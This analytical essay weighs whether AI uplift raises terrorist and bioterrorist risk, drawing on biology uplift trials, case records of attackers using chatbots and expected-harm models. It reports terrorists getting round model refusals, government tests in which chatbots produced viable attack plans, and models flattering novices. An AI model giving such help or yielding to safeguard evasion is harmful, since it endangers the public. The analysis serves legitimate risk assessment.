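Amodei observes that serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change. He thinks violent people were copying one another. If so, a weapon could go unused for years after AI made it feasible, then spread quickly once somebody had used it successfully, as vehicle attacks did.

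### What AI could do to each premise

AI affects the means premise most directly, because it can make a difficult attack more likely to succeed. Google and Anthropic had experts test whether Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could help with biological threats. According to Transformer, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. Their answers flattered the novices, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people than about novices. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked some scientists for using its models in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

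AI may give the most help to specialists, who are the people least likely to want to attack, and this complicates Amodei's argument. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and hardly any of the recipients have attacked anyone. If AI mainly makes specialists more capable, it will increase the number of capable attackers only if some specialists want to attack. The disturbed loner becomes dangerous only if models also become useful to people who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

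AI could also make the choice premise more accurate. An attacker who knows of only two or three methods could ask a model for others, unless it refuses. He could also ask how likely each is to work. Better estimates would not always make him more dangerous. If a candid adviser had told Aum Shinrikyo that its biological agents were harmless, the cult might have given up on them, or it might have turned to chemical weapons sooner and killed more people. A flattering adviser would have encouraged it to keep releasing the biological agents.

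AI could affect the cost premise by shortening preparation and replacing some of the accomplices who might inform the police. In the earlier example, the attacker needed three years to prepare and ran a 2 per cent risk of discovery each month. He had a 48 per cent chance of reaching the attack, and his expected cost was 52. If AI cut the preparation to one year, his chance would rise to 78 per cent and his expected cost would fall to about 22.

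But the company that runs a chatbot may detect and report his suspicious requests, which would raise his monthly risk of discovery. At 4 per cent a month, his chance of reaching the attack would be 61 per cent. Monitoring would have to raise the monthly risk to about 6 per cent to cancel the benefit of the shorter preparation. An attacker who runs a model on his own computer avoids this monitoring, though he may have to use a less capable model.

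AI can reduce how much patience an attack requires, even though it probably does not make people more patient. Someone who would never work on a plan for three years might work on one for three months.

AI is least likely to change the premise about attackers' aims. A group that needs public support doesn't gain a reason to kill more people when killing becomes easier. Chatbots might persuade some people to want violence, but people usually become terrorists through a long and unpredictable process in which other people play a large part. Technology could also remove a weapon's drawback without changing what anyone wants. Groups that want to protect their own side have good reason to avoid contagious diseases, which could spread back to it. Amodei fears that advances in biology could make more selective attacks possible, and such groups might then find biological weapons more attractive.

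### The case against a step change

Some terrorism researchers think such warnings underestimate how conservative attackers are. Terrorists do experiment, but usually with everyday objects rather than advanced science. A chatbot has most of the qualities they look for in a tool, such as low cost and ease of use, but its explanation doesn't give a biological weapon those qualities. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and months of work, and the result may fail. Models also make mistakes, and a user who doesn't recognise them can lose a lot of time.

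Past warnings about technology and terrorism are another reason for doubt. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British prime minister Tony Blair warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists could attack with a few keystrokes. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers in Europe turned to knives and vehicles. Preparing for imagined catastrophes also leaves governments with less money and attention for the attacks that people carry out.

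This history is good evidence that experts and politicians overestimate how quickly terrorists adopt new weapons, but weaker evidence about a technology that supplies skill, because lack of skill may be why the earlier threats never materialised. If terrorists avoided cyberattacks because they didn't know how to carry them out, an AI that supplies the skill removes that reason. But AI changes little if they avoided cyberattacks because breaking computers frightens people less than killing does.

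Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals, adds that AI makes conventional attacks easier too. If it helps with every method, attackers may go on preferring the same ones. Under the formula, if all attacks cost the attacker the same, multiplying every probability of success by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged. However, a simple attack that already succeeds more than half the time cannot become twice as likely to succeed, while one that is very unlikely to succeed could become hundreds of times more likely to. Whether AI makes attackers more likely to choose difficult weapons therefore depends on how much it helps with difficult work, which researchers have begun to measure.

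### Tests on computers

Models do very well at answering questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio introduced in 2025, consists of difficult practical problems that come up when virologists' experiments go wrong. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on it, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit partly because, unlike models, they cannot remember so many scattered facts without years of experience.

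Testing a model on its own does not show what a beginner could do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They worked on computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

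The multiplier sounds more dramatic than the underlying rise in accuracy, which was from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent according to the critical blog post *Novice Uplift?*. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well or when to trust them. However, nearly 90 per cent of participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite safeguards.

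Such tests have also become less informative as models have improved. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together represent much of the process of making a virus, using harmless materials. One group of 76 had the internet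 without AI. The other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For most of the trial these were models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added only in the last weeks.

The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

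Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling of the chance of success, though a modest benefit is most likely. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main result.

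The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it could easily have missed a real one. Its designers had assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In some ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and split the process into separate tasks. They also paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. An attacker would need his own reason to persist, so the trial provides evidence about the means premise but almost none about motivation.

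In other ways the participants were worse off than a determined attacker might be. They had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group became less convinced during the trial that the models were helping them.

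### Whether hands-on skill was the obstacle

The result seemed to support the view that the need for hands-on skill protects us from novices. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, challenged this view using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them completed the task, so hands-on work appeared to be the main difficulty. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) completed the task.

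These mistakes often came from the models' advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of them. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, so later trials could find more uplift. The 41 per cent is probably too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who made the right choice may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. Still, the original figures made hands-on skill look like a bigger obstacle than it was.

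Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, reached a similar conclusion from their own experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience, since misuse may require only basic laboratory skills. Olvera's interviewees thought the necessary skills were much rarer. The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor, but few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

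### Why laboratory trials lag behind the models

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Developers had replaced the models it tested by the time the results came out in February 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still discussed trials with more advanced models as future work. Evidence about the latest models comes mostly from their developers.

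In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm, as Transformer reported. In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with PhD biologists, who scored 64 per cent of the available marks with the model's help and 37 per cent with the internet alone, but even their best plans were not fully viable. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

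These are a company's judgements of its own product, and it has incentives both to overstate and to understate the danger. A reputation for dangerous ability may impress customers, but safeguards are expensive. Amodei writes that filters for detecting biological misuse account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some models.

A model may also be capable of more than an attacker can get it to do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model, but Fable has biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. For an ordinary attacker, the relevant uplift is the help he can get from Fable, a competing model with weaker safeguards or a model he can download.

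### From one task to a whole attack

A severe attack takes many steps, so a modest gain at each could compound into a large one. If an attack had ten independent steps and AI made success at each 1.42 times as likely, the whole attack would be 1.42^10, or about 33, times as likely to succeed. The gain per step is close to that in the earlier example of a complex weapon, where raising the attacker's chance at each step from 0.5 to 0.7 led a harm maximiser to switch to it. The uncertainty also compounds, so the trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 for one task becomes a range of about 0.05 to 15,000 over ten.

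The trial shows no sign that gains multiply like this. A 1.42-fold gain per task would become 2.9-fold over three tasks, but Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the gain for completing all three core tasks, and got 1.32-fold. Steps in real work are not independent, because the same able people tend to succeed at all of them. Wrong advice from the AI model on one step can also cancel its help with the others. A better AI model might get that step right, and the chance of completing the whole process could then rise suddenly.

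Greater laboratory skill does not necessarily increase the number of attacks proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That makes sense if skill is one obstacle among several and novices account for only part of the risk.

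### The three attacks with AI

The three attacks in the first section's example were A (5 deaths, probability 0.6), B (100 deaths, probability 0.05) and C (100,000 deaths, probability 0.0001). Suppose AI raises the probability of C and does not change the other two probabilities. The table shows what the harm maximiser, the logarithmic attacker and the group that needs support would choose if all attacks cost the same.

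| Probability that C succeeds | Expected deaths from C | Harm maximiser chooses | Logarithmic attacker chooses | Group that needs support chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | C | A | A |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | C | A | A |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | C | C | A |

When AI raises C's probability of success from 0.0001 to 0.01, the harm maximiser still chooses C, but his expected death toll rises a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000. The logarithmic attacker still chooses A, which scores 1.08 against 0.12 for C. He switches to C only when its probability passes about one in eleven (0.093), more than 900 times its original value. The group that needs support would reject C even if it were certain to work.

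Choices change most among people who would like to kill without limit but had settled for a smaller attack. One, from the first section, is a harm maximiser who counted the effort and risk of the attacks as 1 for A, 2 for B and 9 for C. He chose B, but he would switch to C if its probability rose by just over a fifth, from 0.0001 to a little more than 0.00012. Another, who ignored any probability below one in a thousand, also chose B and would start to consider C once it reached that level. If C's probability rose to 0.01, both would switch from B, with five expected deaths, to C, with 1,000. Their earlier attacks would have given little warning of the switch, because an attack like B also suits people with much more limited aims.

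Suppose that AI helps with everything, as Olvera expects, and makes all three attacks 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If they all involve the same effort and risk, nobody changes weapon. But the harm maximiser who counts effort and risk switches from B to C, because C's expected harm has grown while the burden of preparing it has stayed the same. His net scores for A, B and C rise from 2, 3 and 1 to 3.5, 5.5 and 6. Help with simple attacks, by contrast, makes the logarithmic attacker less inclined to choose C. If AI made A certain to succeed, its expected toll would rise from three deaths to five, and C would need a success probability of about 0.16 instead of 0.093 for him to prefer it.

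## What attackers have used AI for so far

Some attackers have used chatbots since about 2023, so we can now compare these predictions with a small record. We would expect an attacker who settled for a simple weapon only because a deadlier one was too difficult to ask AI about the deadlier one, and an attacker who has no use for more deaths to ask for help with the attack he was going to carry out anyway.

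### Plots in Europe and North America

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, collected plots in which people used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) to prepare violence. It left out the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, counts "at least eleven" such plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, but analyses twelve. Either figure works out to about one plot every two months.

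Europol, by comparison, listed 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in the European Union in 2025 alone. Even if all twelve plots had taken place there that year, they would equal only about a quarter of Europol's total. The real share of attackers who use AI could be much higher, because a case becomes known only if investigators find the conversations and disclose them. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) points out that security agencies often do not release this information. For example, Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August 2026 who was suspected of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the "potential planning", but have not released the details.

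Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe a notable rise that year in incidents where extremists used AI to prepare attacks. In their database, plotters used AI to learn about explosives and avoiding detection, to create images of their planned attacks, and to get personal advice on tactics. Extremists have long used internet forums and messaging apps for much of this.

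Some increase in known cases of attackers using chatbots was almost inevitable as chatbots became an ordinary way to look things up. If a fifth of all adults ask a chatbot for help with their plans, about a fifth of attackers will probably do so too, whether or not the answers help. Police may also have become more likely to check a suspect's chatbot account. The rise is good evidence that attackers find chatbots convenient, but not that chatbots have made them more dangerous.

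Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that monitors how terrorists use the internet, had recorded more than 30 public cases by July 2026 in which AI served as an "operational assistant". These cases involved at least 11 AI tools. The total is probably higher than ICCT's partly because it also includes mass violence without an extremist motive.

### Attacks by individuals

The table lists three attacks in which one person reportedly used a chatbot beforehand.

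| Attack | Weapon | Outcome | Basis for the claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives in a vehicle | Only the attacker died | Logs from the investigation |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Knife | Three girls wounded | Researchers' analysis; press reports call it alleged |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Gun | Mass shooting | Claims in a lawsuit; OpenAI confirms that it had banned the attacker |

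The strongest evidence of AI use comes from the Las Vegas attack, in which Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International hotel. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, his ChatGPT logs show that he asked for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. Such logs can't show what an attacker would have done if the chatbot had refused, since he might have found the same information with a search engine.

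A 16-year-old who stabbed three classmates in Pirkkala had allegedly spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. If so, the attacker had patience and AI advice and still used a knife. Analysts saw similarities to other misogynist attacks, and all three victims were girls, so the attacker may have cared more about who the victims were than about how many died. But a 16-year-old has little money and few ways to get other weapons, so the choice of a knife is weak evidence about what the attacker wanted.

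The claims about Tumbler Ridge come mainly from a lawsuit by the family of a child who was critically wounded. It alleges that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and that OpenAI knew about the planning. These allegations are not court findings. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker for breaking its rules, but says it saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning" that would have met its threshold for telling the police. After the ban, the attacker opened a second account. According to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police.

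This case weakens the idea that monitoring by AI companies makes preparation riskier for attackers. The company noticed this user, but the risk of arrest rises only if somebody tells the police. If the company only bans an attacker, they can open another account in a few minutes.

The attacker in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 also combined new technology with an old weapon. Broekaert and Clarke write that the man, inspired by Islamic State, used smart glasses in his preparations. He then drove a truck into a crowd.

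### The Delhi bombing

A deadlier case is the car bomb that exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025. In a charge sheet filed in May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency accuses Umar un Nabi, a Kashmiri doctor, of reviving a dormant cell linked to al-Qaeda's regional branch (The Week, 2026). He detonated the bomb from inside the car, killing himself and 11 others and injuring 29.

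According to Tech Against Terrorism, the cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion (McElroy, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, 2026). But the allegation concerns another member of the cell, Jasir Bilal Wani, and Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) describes his questions as being about a rocket, not a car bomb. Even if he asked them, they may have had nothing to do with the 11 deaths. Sources in the investigation agency told reporters more broadly that the cell had used ChatGPT and YouTube to make explosive devices (Deccan Chronicle, *NIA*), so ChatGPT may have contributed to the car bomb. All of this is the prosecution's case, which a court still has to test.

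Nabi is more like the attacker in the original argument than the others are. He was willing to die, had a medical education and belonged to a cell that allegedly used AI. But according to the charge sheet, he picked the Red Fort because it is a "symbol of the Indian state", a reason that does not depend on how many people are there. He had not fixed a date, and investigators think he panicked after the police arrested several people in Srinagar. The attack may therefore have been smaller than he wanted, so the death toll is weak evidence of what he intended.

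### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of how a terrorist organisation uses AI comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, so many were in a position to know how the movement used AI. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported the early findings of his own research.

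The former members said both factions had used AI to improve bombs, maintain captured weapons, plan attacks and work out what had gone wrong in them. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Each faction set up its own AI units, which had five to 20 people each according to Security Management's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. These units put commanders' questions to the models and passed the answers back. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. From about 2023, Islamic State operatives trained selected commanders of the faction allied with it and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions.

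This arrangement partly solves a problem seen in trials of AI assistance, where novices often could not tell good answers from bad ones. An organisation can have its most capable people use the models, just as Palestinian groups had capable planners prepare attacks for their recruits. Trials of individual novices may therefore understate what a group could get from the same model.

The commanders mostly wanted AI to help them fight more efficiently. One former fighter recalled that they had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that they had learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Others described bombs that were less dangerous to their own side. In the first section's formula, these changes lower the cost of an attack without necessarily raising its severity. A harm maximiser who expected to attack again would also want to keep his fighters alive, so the changes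 do not prove that the group's aims were limited. Some former members also said AI had made their explosions larger, which raises severity.

The advice could also get a group's own fighters killed. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died practising it, and eight managed it.

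It is unclear how much AI helped overall. Juelich did not measure this, and her interviewees could only compare their own experience before and after they began using AI. A bomb-maker also gains practice after starting to consult AI, and the networks that taught Boko Haram to use AI had long passed on weapons skills and knowledge of drones. According to HSToday, the study does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But Security Management quotes a passage from the study saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks, that no single improvement would have made possible. Even if that is right, the interviews cannot show how much of the effect came from AI and how much from the foreign trainers.

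The interviews mainly describe AI use in 2024. Former members said models sometimes refused their requests, but trained users could get round the refusals. AI companies say their safeguards have improved greatly since then. However, according to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans in its tests.

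### Interest in mass-casualty weapons

Some of the former members said Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some said they were open to them. Juelich writes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional" but takes this interest as a warning that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons.

This makes Boko Haram a more informative case than a lone attacker with a knife, because at least some of its members were willing to consider much deadlier weapons and the group had staff whose job was to consult AI. If a lack of information had been the only obstacle, we might expect some sign of a programme to develop them. The models may have refused to help, the group may have lacked materials and laboratories, or its leaders may never have been serious. An insurgent army that already kills many people with guns and bombs also has less need of a difficult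 new weapon than a small cell would.

Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, also found in her research that terrorist organisations use AI less for futuristic weapons programmes than for practical help with tasks such as surveillance and choosing targets (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Juelich thinks the debate about catastrophic weapons has drawn attention away from this everyday use.

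Anthropic's decision to block the scientists in September 2026 does not show that any of them wanted to attack anyone, because legitimate research on dangerous diseases can involve much of the same knowledge as work on weapons.

### Whether AI has raised the death toll

Tech Against Terrorism links its cases to more than 70 deaths. With a little over 30 cases, that is roughly 2.3 deaths per case, compared with 1.9 per terrorist attack worldwide in 2025. The difference means very little, because cases in which people die are more likely to become public, and the Delhi bombing alone accounts for about a sixth of the deaths if the total includes it. The victims of an attack linked to a chatbot might also have died without the chatbot.

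To find out what AI added, researchers would need to compare attackers who used it with similar attackers who did not. That would take far more cases than anyone has. In the older data that Clauset and colleagues analysed, 32 per cent of attacks killed somebody. If AI raised this to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 560 attacks with AI and 560 comparable ones without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Average death tolls would be even harder to compare, because a few very deadly attacks can greatly change the average.

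More deaths also do not require more severe attacks. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parts:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

They judge it "likely or probable" that AI-assisted planning will raise the first two, a 55 to 75 per cent chance on the British intelligence scale they use. They call an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 per cent), because AI can help with a plan but does not remove the physical obstacles to carrying it out. These percentages are the chances that each part will rise, not estimates of how much.

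If AI increased the number of attempts by half and the success rate by a fifth, expected harm would rise by 80 per cent (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8), even if no attacker chose a deadlier weapon. The Boko Haram commander who sends 20 men instead of 200 could contribute to such an increase, since he can use the other 180 for more attacks. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, similarly expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, but not to transform terrorism overnight.

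### Who would be missing from these cases

The known cases come from people who carried out an attack, got caught or later agreed to talk. Someone who runs a model on his own computer and tells nobody is much less likely to be among them. Most of the cases also involve people with no evident wish to kill without limit, so both explanations of small attacks predict that they would choose ordinary weapons.

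Even an unbiased sample of 30 attackers would probably miss the rarest kind. If one attacker in 100 were a harm maximiser, the sample would have a 74 per cent chance of containing none. If one in 1,000 were, the chance would be 97 per cent. If all 30 used guns, knives and bombs, that would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that most attackers switch to the worst available weapon once they have AI, but almost no evidence about whether a few would.

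The cases also lag behind the technology. Much of what is known about Boko Haram's use of AI concerns models from 2024, and the attacks in Las Vegas and Pirkkala took place in the first half of 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that one of its models could meaningfully help people without specialist training. An attacker who began working with such a model at that point might need many more months, and access to a version without strict safeguards.

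Unsuccessful requests to chatbots would be more informative than the attacks. A man who asks a chatbot about a biological weapon, gets a refusal and then stabs someone will appear in a database as a knife attacker. His conversations would show that he had wanted to do something much worse. AI companies hold such conversations, intelligence agencies hold classified reports, and researchers like Juelich have their interviews, but Hersman observes that nobody has a secure way to combine this evidence. She has proposed a centre where government officials with security clearances and representatives of AI companies could do so.

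## Estimating the risk when few attackers seek maximal harm

Until someone combines this evidence, any estimate of the total risk has to allow for attackers who are missing from the known cases. There may be very few of them, but each can add far more to the total than the average attacker does.

### One harm maximiser among a thousand attackers

Suppose 1,000 attackers each choose among the three attacks in the first section's example. Of these, 999 choose A, which has a 0.6 probability of killing five people, so their combined expected toll is 2,997 deaths. The remaining attacker wants to maximise harm and chooses C, which would kill 100,000.

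| Probability that C succeeds | Harm maximiser's expected deaths | Expected deaths from all 1,000 | Harm maximiser's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 3,007 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,997 | 25% |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 5,997 | 50% |

The typical attacker chooses A in every row. The harm maximiser is the exception, but the death toll would probably not reveal this, because even with a 0.01 chance of success, the harm maximiser kills nobody 99 times in 100.

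The typical attacker is a better guide to the risk when harm maximisers are rarer. If only one attacker in 10,000 were a harm maximiser, with a 0.01 probability of success, harm maximisers would account for 3 per cent of expected deaths instead of 25 per cent. Their share depends on how common they are, how likely they are to succeed and how many people they would kill, and we can learn little about the first two from past attacks.

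### Attackers who ignore the cost

Costs and penalties can deter most attackers from the worst attack without deterring all of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes this effect for cyberattacks on finance, using a scenario in which many firms' AI agents all run on one shared model. An attacker can strike a single firm, or strike the shared model and harm every firm at once. The shared model is better defended, and attacking it carries a greater risk of identification and retaliation.

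Let K be the number of firms, M the harm to each if the shared model fails, v the harm from an attack on a single firm, and λ the value the attacker puts on a unit of harm. If attacking the shared model costs an extra amount d in effort and expected retaliation, the attacker prefers it when λMK − d is greater than λv, which means

K > v/M + d/(λM).

With invented values of M = 1, v = 5 and d = 100, an attacker with λ = 1 attacks the shared model only if more than 105 firms use it. The threshold falls to 15 firms when λ = 10, and is close to five for an attacker who cares about almost nothing but harm. Better defences therefore deter thieves long before saboteurs.

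Nagaraj and Lee then prove a theorem about the largest losses. Suppose saboteurs who hit the shared model cause a fraction p of all losses, each of the same catastrophic size, and every other loss is smaller. Banks often measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average of the worst 1 per cent of losses, or of some other small fraction. For any fraction up to p, the expected shortfall equals the catastrophic loss whatever the thieves do, because saboteurs caused all the losses being averaged.

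The theorem assumes two kinds of attacker in a fixed mix, a catastrophic loss of fixed size, and thieves who can never cause a loss as large. The conclusion that the largest losses come from saboteurs follows almost directly from these assumptions. The numbers in the work are illustrative, and none comes from a real market. The theorem doesn't give the size of p. Among the 1,000 attackers above, with C at 0.01, p is 0.001%. The worst 0.001% of attacks kill 100,000 people each, but the worst 1% kill only about 105 on average.

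Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the history of cyber incidents is a biased guide to the worst case. Most incidents were crimes for profit, and firms absorbed them without lasting damage. They attribute the bias to attackers' incentives rather than to a small sample, but sample size matters too. If the mix of attackers stayed fixed, a long enough record would include saboteurs' attacks in the right proportion. Incentives become the bigger problem when they change. If many more firms adopt the same model, the older incidents will date from a time when even a saboteur may have preferred a smaller target.

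### A model of epidemics caused by lone attackers

To estimate a real risk, someone has to put numbers on the rare attackers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for one scenario, in which one to five people with no direction from an organisation or state cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × escalation × deaths per epidemic.

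It compares the present with a future in which a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus within three months, and security experts rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The Active Site trial found no sign that mid-2025 models had such a large effect on novices. The estimates for the future leave out any new safeguards because they are meant to show what safeguards would be worth.

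Righetti divides people who could afford the equipment into three groups. The table gives his central values, with an arrow where AI changes them. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
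| Of those, could also manage the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected successful releases a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The laboratory figures depend heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in one month of effort, about a third would continue for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year. He drew on terrorist case histories and a survey of forecasters, and checked the result against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. The forecasters thought that graduates would have a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months and 7 per cent after a year. Most of the graduates' expected successes therefore come from the few who would persist for a year or more. AI would greatly increase the number of capable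 people only if it helped those who give up after three to six months.

Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory work, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Direct evidence is scarce, so Righetti uses other difficult crimes for comparison. In one database, 45 per cent of attempts to obtain CBRN weapons succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons did. He uses large heists as an upper bound (18 of 23 succeeded) and plots against American presidents as a lower bound (two of 32 injured their target). He then raises the estimate for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, because they are probably more capable than average. Some of the report's tables label his operational success rates as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the model uses them as success rates.

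The fifth quantity is the chance that a successful release grows into an epidemic. Righetti estimates it at 20 per cent, with a range from 10 to 40. He withholds much of his reasoning for security reasons, and the experts he surveyed were split over whether any suitable agent is known. Using natural epidemics as a guide, he estimates an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The average is sensitive to the largest epidemics. Most of the estimates he compared lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

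The expected releases in the table add up to 0.008 a year without AI and 0.057 with it. Multiplying these totals by 20 per cent gives an annual chance of an epidemic of 0.16 per cent without AI and 1.1 per cent with it. Righetti ran simulations over the whole range of each quantity and got nearly the same results, 0.15 and 1.05 per cent.

AI also changes who causes the risk. Without it, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of expected releases, although they are a small minority of capable people. With AI, they account for a fifth, and graduates without a doctorate account for 60 per cent.

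### The assumed rate of attempts

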